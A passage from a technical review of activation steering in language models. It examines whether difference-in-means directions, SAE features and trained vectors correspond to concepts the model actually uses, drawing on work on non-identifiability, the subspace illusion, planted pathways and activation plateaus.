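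In the contrast set, every non-sycophantic answer began with "No" and every sycophantic one with "Yes", so the tested direction may partly be a direction for saying "No". None of the three families could have detected this possible confound. Sign randomisation can't separate sycophancy from the first word, because swapping the examples in a pair swaps both.

### What to ask of a specificity claim

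If steering with a direction has a stronger effect than steering with random directions, the effect isn't just a response to any disturbance of that size. To show that the effect is specific to one concept, researchers also need to compare the direction with directions for other concepts, built in the same way. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, the past-tense vector in Qwen easily beat a random vector but failed the comparison with vectors for other concepts.

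Raj made a broader comparison of this kind, steering along the direction for each behaviour and measuring the other six. Each push was a fifth as long as a typical activation. On average, the probability of the measured behaviour changed by 0.036 at the most responsive depth and by 0.006 to 0.016 at the others. These changes are small next to the average gain of 0.124 from steering along the behaviour's own direction, although that gain was measured at layers and strengths chosen to suit the direction.

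Researchers usually search for the layer and strength at which the tested direction works best, then run the controls only there. Raj scanned every layer for each behaviour, then tried nine layers at eight nonzero strengths. He measured the effect on new questions, so luck in the search didn't inflate it. But a random direction might have worked better at some other layer. A stricter comparison would also search for the best layer and strength for each control, then use new questions for the final score.

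Researchers should report the steering dose as a number and describe the text on which they measured it. If they matched only the lengths of the directions, they can still report the KL divergence for each one, so readers can see whether the controls changed the model's output less.

A paper should report the distribution of the controls' signed effects, because an average near zero is compatible with large positive and negative effects. It should also give each control's cosine with the tested direction beside that control's effect. The cosine takes one line of arithmetic and no further model runs, and it shows whether the tested direction outperformed a control nearly parallel to it or only orthogonal ones.

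## Whether steering success picks out one direction

A specificity test compares a direction only with controls the researcher chose, so an untried direction may steer just as well. In the SteerCheck experiment, directions more than 70 degrees away from the tested one kept most of its effect, which suggests that there can be many such directions. A single direction can also produce several unrelated behaviours, depending on the steering strength. Successful steering therefore does not establish which direction corresponds to which concept.

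### Different vectors with the same effect

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that many vectors can have the same effect. For a small push, the model's logits change by roughly

o(h + αv) − o(h) ≈ αJv

where o(h) is the list of logits for activation h. J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes per unit of change in each entry of the activation. If n is a vector with Jn = 0, then

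J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n steer alike. The vectors that J turns into zero make up its null space. Any multiple of n is also in the null space, so a single nonzero n is enough to give infinitely many vectors that steer like v. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same observations.

Suppose activations have three entries (x, y, z) and the model has two logits, x + z and y + z. Adding n = (1, 1, −1) to the activations changes neither logit. Steering with either v = (1, 0, 0) or v − n = (0, −1, 1) therefore has the same effect, raising the first logit by 1 and leaving the second unchanged. No test of the output can distinguish these two vectors, even though they are at right angles.

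In a real model, J may have no null space. It has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation entry, and because it has many more rows than columns, every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and argue that the effective rank of J is lower, meaning that only some directions have a noticeable effect. But a direction with a weak effect isn't in the null space, and a long enough push along it will noticeably change the logits. The approximate version of the claim is plausible, because Wang and colleagues found that sensitivity is spread unevenly in the smallest GPT-2.

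J also differs from prompt to prompt, while the proof treats its null space as fixed. For v and v + n to steer alike on every prompt, n has to be in the null space of every prompt's J. If each prompt were sensitive to only 60 of 4,096 dimensions, but always to a different 60, then no direction would be inert for all of 69 prompts. Real prompts presumably share many sensitive directions, but the number would have to be measured.

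The formula also holds only for small pushes, and its error grows with the square of α. Even if Jn = 0, adding a very long n changes the output, because rescaling then weakens the signal from the prompt.

The theorem also applies only to outputs. A researcher who can read the activations can tell v from v + n, because the difference between the two class means is one particular vector, regardless of which directions the later layers ignore. Difference-in-means is therefore still well defined, but by the theorem, the output alone cannot show that this vector, rather than v + n, is the model's feature.

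### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath computed difference-in-means directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B and scored the outputs with ready-made text classifiers. They compared vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated two vectors as equivalent if the value was below 0.2.

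In the main test, they added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to v and steered with the sum on 100 new prompts. Over ten such vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 texts would differ by about 0.11 by chance alone, so the added vector hardly changed the scores.

That may be because the added vector n was short. The researchers left v at its original length, and if that length is 5, v + n has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with v. The added vectors were also random rather than chosen from a null space, and random vectors of moderate length rarely change a trait much. Even so, when the researchers tried 50 of them per trait, the average d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

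Equivalence also means little unless v has a clear effect. If steering with v barely changes a text's formality, then v + n, −v and no steering will all look equivalent to v. The tables for these tests compare v with v + n but not with an unsteered model.

For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the first principal component of the activations. Its cosine similarity with the difference-in-means direction ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and d stayed below 0.27. They highlight sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors are 123 degrees apart and d is 0.19. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so its negative, with a cosine of 0.54, is equally valid. If both signs had about the same effect as the difference-in-means direction, the simplest explanation would be that none of the vectors did much. Steering with −v as well would settle this.

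The equivalence did not hold in one test. On prompts like those used to compute the directions, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers for the two traits, but d is calculated by dividing by the spread of the scores, so the extra spread from noise should make d smaller.

### The size of the inert space

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of activation space is inert. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the dimensions along which these varied noticeably, which came to between 57 and 63 in Llama and between 116 and 139 in Qwen. They treated the rest as inert. (By their formula, 57 out of Llama's 4,096 dimensions gives an inert share of 98.6%, not the 94.3% in their table.)

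With one activation per prompt, the activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have looked inert regardless of how the model used them. More prompts would help, but the measurement would still show where activations vary rather than what the later layers respond to. A model can be very sensitive to a direction along which its activations never vary, as in Guo and colleagues' example of two coordinates that always agree. The paper lists the lack of a link to J among its limitations.

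Its own logit measurements are more direct. This time n had the same length as v. The table shows how far steering with v moved the next-token logits, and how far adding n then moved them.

| Trait | Qwen, steering with v | Qwen, adding n | Llama, steering with v | Llama, adding n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 44 | 41 | 119 | 64 |
| Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 206 | 121 |
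| Politeness | 53 | 53 | 117 | 99 |
| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 120 | 85 |

Adding n moved the logits at least half as far as steering did in every case, and slightly farther than steering did for truthfulness in Qwen. If n were in the null space, adding it would have moved them very little or not at all.

The paper interprets these numbers differently, because adding n moved the logits only 47 to 73% as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length did. But replacing v involves two changes, removing v and adding the random vector, while adding n involves one. If the two changes move the logits in unrelated directions, their distances combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. For truthfulness in Qwen this gives √(113² + 118²) = 163, and the measured distance was 166. The same calculation comes within 7% of the measured distance in nine of the ten cases. So the added vectors appear to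 have been about as disruptive as random vectors of the same length.

### One score leaves thousands of directions open

Even without an inert space, many directions can steer about equally well. A steering test usually reduces each text to one score m, such as its formality. A small push changes m by about α(g·v), where g is again the gradient. If a vector w is at right angles to g, adding it to v doesn't change this amount. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 independent choices of w for one prompt, and at least 3,996 that work for all of 100 prompts.

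Such a w may change the output a great deal, as long as the change doesn't affect the score. This explanation fits the logit measurements better than the idea that w lies in an inert space. Scoring other traits, such as fluency and factual accuracy, and testing on new prompts would partly remedy the problem by adding constraints. Two vectors that tie on formality may then differ on the added tests. The same argument applies to an SAE feature that ties with difference-in-means on a concept rating.

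Later layers can also give different steering vectors similar effects. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that refusal vectors act through similar circuits however they are obtained, and that about 10% of the connections between the model's parts are enough to reproduce the steering. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) finds sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all control refusal. It also shows that removing one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are perpendicular.

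A deliberate search can find far more than five such directions. One experiment on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model started with a vector that made the model write code when added at layer 8. It then used gradient descent to search for other vectors that produced the same activations at layer 16, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones in the 2,048-dimensional space. Roughly the first 800 also made the model write code.

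All 800 vectors could work because each has a small component along one true "code" direction. The squares of their cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so a typical cosine is at most 1/√800, or 0.035. The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. At a cosine of 0.035, adding a vector of length 20 moves the activation 0.7 units along the code direction. The original would move it equally far with a cosine of 0.1. A cosine that low is plausible, since the tested direction in SteerCheck had a cosine of only 0.154 with the gradient of its score. A small shared component would also explain why the new vectors stopped working when shortened to 7.

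If this account is right, the average of 20 of the vectors should steer about as well as a typical one, because averaging preserves their average component along the code direction and cancels much of the rest. But the average didn't produce code until it was scaled back up to the length of the individual vectors, so the model was evidently responding to more than the distance along one fixed direction. The vectors are also so long that ordinary text probably never produces anything like them.

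### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's single vector v for four tasks is an example of the reverse problem. Adding α₁v steers for one task alone, adding α₂v steers for another, and so on. He presents this as a counterexample to the assumption that a feature's intensity is length along its direction. Under that assumption, if v stood for one concept, adding a larger multiple of v would produce more of that concept. One of the tasks is to produce text that an LLM judge rates as negative in sentiment. He chose negative rather than positive sentiment because the model's ordinary answers already tend to be slightly positive.

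He found the vector by gradient descent on what he calls a KL-regularised likelihood objective. For task i, an objective of this kind has the form

−log P(y | αᵢv) + λ · KL

where y is a response that shows the wanted behaviour and P is its probability under steering. The KL term penalises unwanted changes in the model's predictions, and λ sets its weight. Adding up such losses for four fixed strengths gives a single target for v. With thousands of entries to adjust and only four behaviours to produce, the search has a lot of freedom.

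Hewitt's other experiment tests the assumption that features combine by addition. He trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer well for their own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their concepts, the sum should have produced a mixture of the first two behaviours.

Both results count against reading a vector's meaning off its behaviour at one strength. Whether they show that the model itself is nonlinear is less clear, because a trained vector can be a mixture of several features. Suppose f₁, f₂ and f₃ are perfectly linear features, and a behaviour appears only when its feature rises by at least 3. Take

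v₁ = 4f₁ − 4f₂ + 2f₃
v₂ = −4f₁ + 4f₂ + 2f₃

Then v₁ produces only the first behaviour and v₂ only the second. Their sum is 4f₃, which produces only the third. Everything before the final threshold is exactly additive, as the linear representation hypothesis requires.

A mixture can explain part of the four-strength result too. Suppose three possible outputs have logits 6, 4 + α and −2 + 2α, where α is the steering strength. Without steering, the first logit is the largest. At α = 4 the logits are 6, 8 and 6, so the second is largest, and at α = 8 they are 6, 12 and 14, so the third is largest. The output switches twice although every logit is linear in α. This explanation works only for behaviours that compete with one another, such as answering in French or in Spanish. Negative sentiment is compatible with many other behaviours, so a linear mixture that produced it at a low strength should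 produce more of it at a higher one. If negative sentiment disappears instead, scaling can't describe what the model is doing. The four-strength experiment is therefore the more serious challenge to the hypothesis.

### Whether trained vectors are natural

One objection to Hewitt is that his vectors are artificial. They were optimized by gradient descent to have this odd property, much as the hundreds of code vectors were optimized to produce code. A difference in means is computed from the model's own activations, so it may not have the same property.

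Hewitt anticipates this reply and rejects the distinction, partly because trained vectors steer better. He grants that some directions may be truly linear, at least in some contexts, but he objects to relying on linearity as a general rule, particularly in safety work.

Better steering doesn't make a vector more natural, because steering is what the training optimises. His stronger point is that anyone who sees a difference between natural and unnatural vectors should define it. Knowing where a vector came from doesn't help much either. Turner and colleagues took their anger vector from the model's own activations, yet they had to make it far longer than an activation before it worked. Naturalness seems to be a property of the steered activation rather than of the vector.

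One possible definition measures how far the steered activation h′ lies from ordinary ones, relative to their spread:

D² = (h′ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

Here μ is the mean of ordinary activations and Σ is their covariance. In the earlier example, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, a push of length 2 from the mean gives a D of 1.5 standard deviations along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, and 4.5 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. A push would count as natural if D stayed within the range found on ordinary text. This criterion is rough, since it would miss curved arrangements such as the circle of weekdays, and estimating Σ takes many activations.

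A definition like this makes the dispute testable. One could repeat Hewitt's training with a limit on D at all four strengths. If gradient descent still found a vector for four tasks, the reply that such vectors are unnatural would fail, at least on this definition. If a serious search found none, the reply would have some support, and steering with vectors within the limit would be better evidence about features than steering with vectors that exceed it.

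Testing the other half of the dispute, which concerns difference-in-means, requires no special training. Jalal-Kamali's steady dose-response curve for such a direction is the result expected from scaling, but counting clarifying questions can't show whether an unrelated behaviour also appeared as the steering strength increased. A fuller test would compute difference-in-means directions for Hewitt's tasks, sweep each through the range of strengths where the text stays coherent, and score every task at every strength. It would then add the directions in pairs and check whether the behaviours combine or a third one appears.

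## Whether the model itself uses the direction

Steering alters an activation, and the output shows what the later layers do with the altered version. Even when steering works perfectly, the unsteered model may not use the direction at all. The altered activation may be far outside the range that ordinary text produces, or it may activate a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary text.

### Comparing a push with natural variation

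A simple first check is to record the component v·h, with v scaled to length 1, on a large sample of ordinary text and compare those values with the ones steering produces. Suppose the component averages 2 on texts without the concept and 6 on texts with it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. For an average text without the concept, a steering strength of 4 raises the component to 6, the average for texts with the concept. A strength of 8 raises it to 10, which is 2.7 standard deviations above that average, so a few real texts may reach it. A strength of 40 raises it to 42, which is 24 standard deviations above that average, and the experiment shows how later layers react to a value they never receive from ordinary text.

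You can't tell from the strength α alone which case applies. When a difference-in-means vector keeps its original length, α is a multiple of the gap between the two class means, and that gap can be large or tiny compared with the spread. In the example above the gap is 4, so steering with α = 10 moves the activation about 27 standard deviations. If the gap were 0.3, the same α would move it 2 standard deviations. Braun found that the activation differences of individual pairs had similar lengths across datasets, but the averaged vectors differed widely in length because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel.

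*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares altered activations in Gemma 3 with natural ones by length and cosine similarity. Steering and two other interventions multiplied an activation's length by between 0.91 and 1.10. For pairs of natural activations, the middle 90% of length ratios ran from 0.90 to 1.11. The cosine similarity between altered and original activations stayed above 0.99, but the middle 90% for natural pairs began at 0.997, so a value above 0.99 could still fall below that range.

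Neither the change in length nor the cosine accounts for how much activations naturally vary along v, so a push can barely change either one and still be extreme in that direction. For example, adding a push of length 5 along v to an activation of length 100 at right angles to it multiplies the activation's length by 1.001, and the cosine between the old and new activations is 0.999. If activations naturally vary along v with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same push is ten standard deviations long.

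*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the activation that results from adding a difference-in-means vector. A model can receive only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation almost never lands on one of them. This matters for safety tests because behaviour that an experimenter gets by steering need not be reachable by a user who can only type. The theorem doesn't show that the shift is large, since it applies equally to a shift of a billionth of the natural gap.

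### Waking an idle pathway

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how far altered activations differ from natural ones for three methods: patching with a difference in means, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and a version of DAS. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from one another. Grant and colleagues call such a difference harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

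Their worked example shows that a difference-in-means vector can do this at a strength of 1. The activations have four entries:

- with the concept: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- without it: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The next layer has three units, and the network outputs "yes" if any of them is active. One unit is active on the first positive example and another on the second. The third computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero on all four examples.

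The difference in means is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the negative example (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The two units that normally detect the concept stay inactive, but the third unit rises to 0.5, so the answer flips to "yes" through a unit that no natural input activates. Adding v to the other negative example also flips the answer, but through a unit that the first positive example uses. So the same vector at the same strength can change the answer through the model's normal mechanism on one input and through an abnormal one on another.

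Checking the component along v would have revealed the problem. The dot product with v is 0.5 for both positive examples, but steering raised it to 0.75 for the first negative example, because that example started out closer to the positive ones than the average negative does. Patching, which sets the dot product to the natural value of 0.5, gives (0.33, 0.33, 1, −0.33). This vector activates none of the three units, and the answer stays "no".

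### The subspace illusion

Even patching can change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how. Suppose that one part of a network has activations (a, b), where a is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and b is always 0. Changing a has no effect on later layers, but changing b would. This part of the network therefore contributes nothing to the behaviour, and another part carries the signal.

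Now patch along v = (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two entries equally. The component along v is 0.71 on a text with the concept and −0.71 on a text without it. Copying the first value into the second text gives

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The entry b has risen from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the concept were present. Patching along a or b alone would not change the output, because later layers don't use a, and b is the same in both texts. Patching along the mixed direction v works because a differs between the texts and the patch adds half of that difference to b. The result, (0, 1), is unlike either natural activation, although its component along v, 0.71, is a natural value.

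Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the smallest GPT-2, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gave something to. The model should complete them with "Mary". They used DAS to train two directions for the order of the names, one in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to matter little for the task and one in the residual stream just after it. The feed-forward layer's hidden activations have 3,072 entries but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later. The residual stream has no such dimensions, so they substituted the directions that do not affect three important attention heads.

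The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model has no preference between the names on average.

| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read removes most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues expect directions like this in most feed-forward layers between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. They found one that worked even after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which every signal at that token has to pass through.

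### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a good feature direction can also have a large inert part.

Their example, taken from Makelov and colleagues' own paper, is a toy network that copies its input x. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third entry carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass the test. But its inert part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20% of the effect.

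That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If one rescales it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does according to the reply, patching along it keeps the whole effect. This is contrary to the claim, in a footnote to the reply, that rescaling would make matters worse. Rescaling also keeps the whole effect for the illusory direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), because the toy network has a single output and both directions leave a multiple of the same remainder. So the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles.

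The reply also questions the evidence from real models. The feed-forward direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7% but flipped only 4.2% of answers. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of this size important for a single component, since three such components would change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training may have found only a direction that produces one particular answer.

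Neither objection explains the −8% in the table. If the layer passed on the order of the names, replacing its whole activation with one from a sentence with the opposite order should have carried that information over. Instead, the replacement had a small effect in the opposite direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer could contain two signals that normally cancel, but they think it unlikely that many layers would contain such pairs.

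A difference-in-means direction is much less prone to this problem than one trained by gradient descent. In the two-entry example, the difference in means is (2, 0), which gives b no weight, so adding it has no effect, as it should. But this protection weakens at high steering strengths. If b differed by 0.01 on average between the two classes, the vector would be (2, 0.01), and steering with α = 100 would raise b by 1, as much as the misleading patch did.

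### Planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The models had to choose between singular and plural verbs, or between "he" and "she". The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active if an intervention pushed later activations beyond their natural range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off and repeated the intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

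On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than guessing at identifying wrong-route successes, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Those successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can tip the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own route often needs a larger one. An activation that looks ordinary at the steered layer is therefore weak evidence that later layers are using the model's own route.

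Their own detector restricts each neuron in the later layers to the range of values it takes on natural texts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. When a planted pathway drove neurons outside their ranges, the detector's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00. When the pathway used values within those ranges but in an unusual combination, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

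Training a direction makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. Gradient descent produced directions that used them even though the models had their own mechanism for the task.

In unmodified models, on average at most 0.2% of difference-in-means successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range, which is encouraging. But the strongest pushes were only five times the difference between the class means, so the result doesn't cover steering at 26 or 77 times the natural change. The check would also have missed nearly all pathways that combine ordinary values, since it detected at most 2.6% of the planted ones.

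### Editing a value that the model computes with

Shih and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses an internal value, by changing the value and checking whether the next step of the computation started from the new one. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written the bit, they edited the activation to represent the opposite value and left the text unchanged.

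The edit was an unscaled difference in means: the average activation for the state with the bit flipped minus the average for the actual state, keeping only the part within 16 chosen directions. If the model uses this value, the next state should be what the next move produces from the edited state. This happened in 80% of cases with one set of rules for the moves and 91% with another. The same kind of edit along random or perpendicular directions had this effect about 2% of the time.

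Changing the next move changed the next state to match, so the edit didn't simply promote one answer. In another test, the researchers copied in an activation from a text where the state had led to a different continuation. With the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the other text's continuation in 20%.

This is far better evidence that the model uses the direction than a change in tone or topic, but the case was favourable because the researchers had trained the model to write the state at a known token and knew the rule for updating it. Sentiment has no such rule, but one could still ask several questions about an edited film review, such as how many stars the writer gave the film and whether they would see it again, and check whether each answer changes as it should.

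Shih and colleagues then steered the same model with a function vector, the average of selected attention heads' outputs. This vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But its cosine similarity with the direct edit was only about 0.25, and no more than 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the value. Someone looking only at the output could therefore have concluded that the two interventions were the same.

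### Function vectors and the model's own activations

In Shih and colleagues' experiments on verb tense and translation, the function vectors that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the natural change between a scrambled prompt and a correct one.

The table shows the effects of pushes that are all as long as the function vector. The scale is the same as before, where 1 is the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations from that layer on.

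| Direction | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Difference in means, correct minus scrambled prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| The same difference for the individual prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the function vector for the task clearly helps. Steering along the natural change doesn't help even at 26 times its normal size, so the function vector isn't exaggerating what a correct prompt does at this layer. An effect can therefore be specific to a direction without showing that the model uses that direction. In Qwen, the difference in means works about as well as the function vector, but so does the vector for an unrelated task. With only 64 prompts per model, the order of the top four directions in Qwen means little. Shih and colleagues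 warn against treating the contrast as a general difference between Qwen and Llama, since each model had its own task and layer.

They also tested whether the models soon turn the added vector into a task representation of their own. If so, subtracting the vector a few layers later should leave the effect in place. In all 14 cases they followed up, subtracting it removed the task-specific effect until late in the network (layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama). So for most of the network, the effect depended on the vector itself remaining in the residual stream.

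The test with two swapped answer labels gives a clearer idea of what the vectors promote. Let g₀ be the change that steering makes to the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. Then

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S measures the effect that follows the correct answer, and T measures the effect that stays with one label regardless of its meaning. A vector that represented "the correct answer" would have a positive S and a T near zero.

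In Qwen, S was −0.315 and T was −1.094, so g₀ = T + S = −1.41 and g₁ = T − S = −0.78. Steering therefore favoured label 1 under both assignments. In Llama, S was −0.250 and T was 0.225. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%. Because S was negative in both models, the vectors do not simply promote the correct answer, but these results don't show what they do instead.

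### Activation plateaus

The experiments so far test whether a given push resembles what the model does by itself. Another approach looks for directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. In an interim report, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported that small pushes on a real activation hardly change the output, so a graph of the change against the size of the push starts with a flat stretch, called an activation plateau. It also reported that the plateau ends sooner for pushes toward another real activation than for random pushes.

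Superposition offers an explanation for the plateau, because later layers need to filter out the slight interference between overlapping feature directions. If a later unit does not respond to changes of less than 1 along its feature direction, a push of length 1 along that direction reaches the threshold. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the feature, so a push along it has to be about 64 units long. A short plateau would then be a sign that a direction is one of the model's features.

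One experiment used this idea to compare difference-in-means directions with SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. The researchers computed a direction from English to Mandarin in each model, using 30 matched prompts per language. In Gemma, they also computed directions from male to female and from Python to Haskell. They then rotated the last token's activation toward each direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The random directions used for comparison were differences between activations on unrelated web texts, which makes them a stricter baseline than completely random vectors.

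In all three models, steering along the difference-in-means directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than steering along the SAE features. Most of the SAE features behaved like the random directions. The result held when the researchers added vectors without keeping the length fixed, and when they measured the change in the next-token probabilities. It also held for SAE features that were active on the Mandarin text rather than the English. The researchers conclude that SAEs may not find the features the model computes with, and that difference-in-means may come closer to finding them.

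A follow-up with six models and more concepts, including sentiment and verb tense, found that difference-in-means directions also had a stronger effect than mixtures of them. The mixtures lie in the same part of the space, so this result helps to answer the objection that difference-in-means directions stand out only because they lie where activations vary a lot.

The choice of comparison still matters. Lee (2024) found that the baseline pushes in some earlier tests of this kind partly subtracted the original activation, which inflated their effect. The web-text differences avoid this problem. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports that the directions of sparser SAEs influence the output more, so a result for one set of SAEs may not hold for another.

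The three-model experiment also pushed activations at very early layers, layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers follow. The difference remained at layer 8 in Gemma, but researchers usually steer in the middle of a network. The experiment used only three contrasts, and switching from English to Mandarin changes nearly every possible next word. An SAE feature for a narrow topic could be just as real but affect the next token much less.

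The size of a response does not show what the direction means. If sensitivity were the only test, even Turner and colleagues' gibberish vector might qualify as a feature. There is some evidence that the language direction in Qwen3 is meaningful, because the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% at an angle of roughly 20 degrees, close to the peak of the response curve.

Rotating an activation by 20 degrees moves it by about a third of its length. To test whether the model uses the direction at that scale, one would mark on the response curve the distance between real English and Mandarin activations along that direction. If the plateau ends within that distance, differences that occur in ordinary text are large enough to affect later layers. If the plateau extends past it, the model is sensitive to the direction, but there is no evidence that the model uses it.

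## How the choice of test and measure changes the result

A steering score is usually an average over many inputs, for one kind of answer, and often at the steering strength that worked best. Each of these choices can make the same direction look good or bad. Some affect learned features and the difference-in-means baseline alike, while others favour one of them.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

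In 2024 Tan and colleagues reported that steering vectors with a good average effect often push individual inputs in the unintended direction. Braun measured how often this happens on his 36 sets of two-choice questions. Let m be the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The effect on one question is

Δm = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

and steering moves the question the wrong way if Δm is negative. This happened for about a third of all questions, and for between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. Even in the six datasets that were easiest to steer, where the average Δm was between 2.1 and 3.2 depending on the type of prompt, 9.5 to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. In the six hardest datasets about half did, as one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

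A steering vector's average effect can hide negative effects on individual questions. If the effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.3, a third of them are negative. A vector that has an effect of exactly 1 on every question has the same average, but it is much better evidence of a feature, because the linear representation hypothesis predicts that adding the same vector strengthens the concept in every text.

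Which questions steering fails on depends partly on the type of prompt used to make the vector. Braun's vectors from different types of prompt tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and the correlation was negative for some pairs of prompt types.

Averaging the steering effect over inputs hides the inputs where steering moves the model's behaviour the wrong way. This applies to both SAE features and difference-in-means directions, so averaging doesn't favour either, but a comparison of averages will miss a difference in how consistently they steer.

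### Agreement among the contrast pairs

Braun found two properties of a contrast set that predict how well its vector steers. One is agreement, the average cosine similarity between v and the activation difference dᵢ of each pair. The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along v, measured as the gap between their means divided by their standard deviation. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of each correlated significantly with a larger average effect and with fewer wrong-way questions.

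The length of v also depends on how closely the dᵢ agree. Because v is the average of the dᵢ, their average component along v equals the length of v. If every dᵢ has length L, the average cosine between the dᵢ and v is therefore |v|/L. In the most steerable datasets, the dᵢ were about twice as long as v, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long, which corresponds to one below 0.25.

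Braun added v at its original length, so datasets with better agreement generally got longer pushes as well. A longer push can have a larger effect even if its direction is no better, so the link between agreement and effect size may partly reflect length. This is less of a concern for the link between agreement and questions where steering has the opposite of the intended effect, since the length of a small push doesn't affect the sign of its effect.

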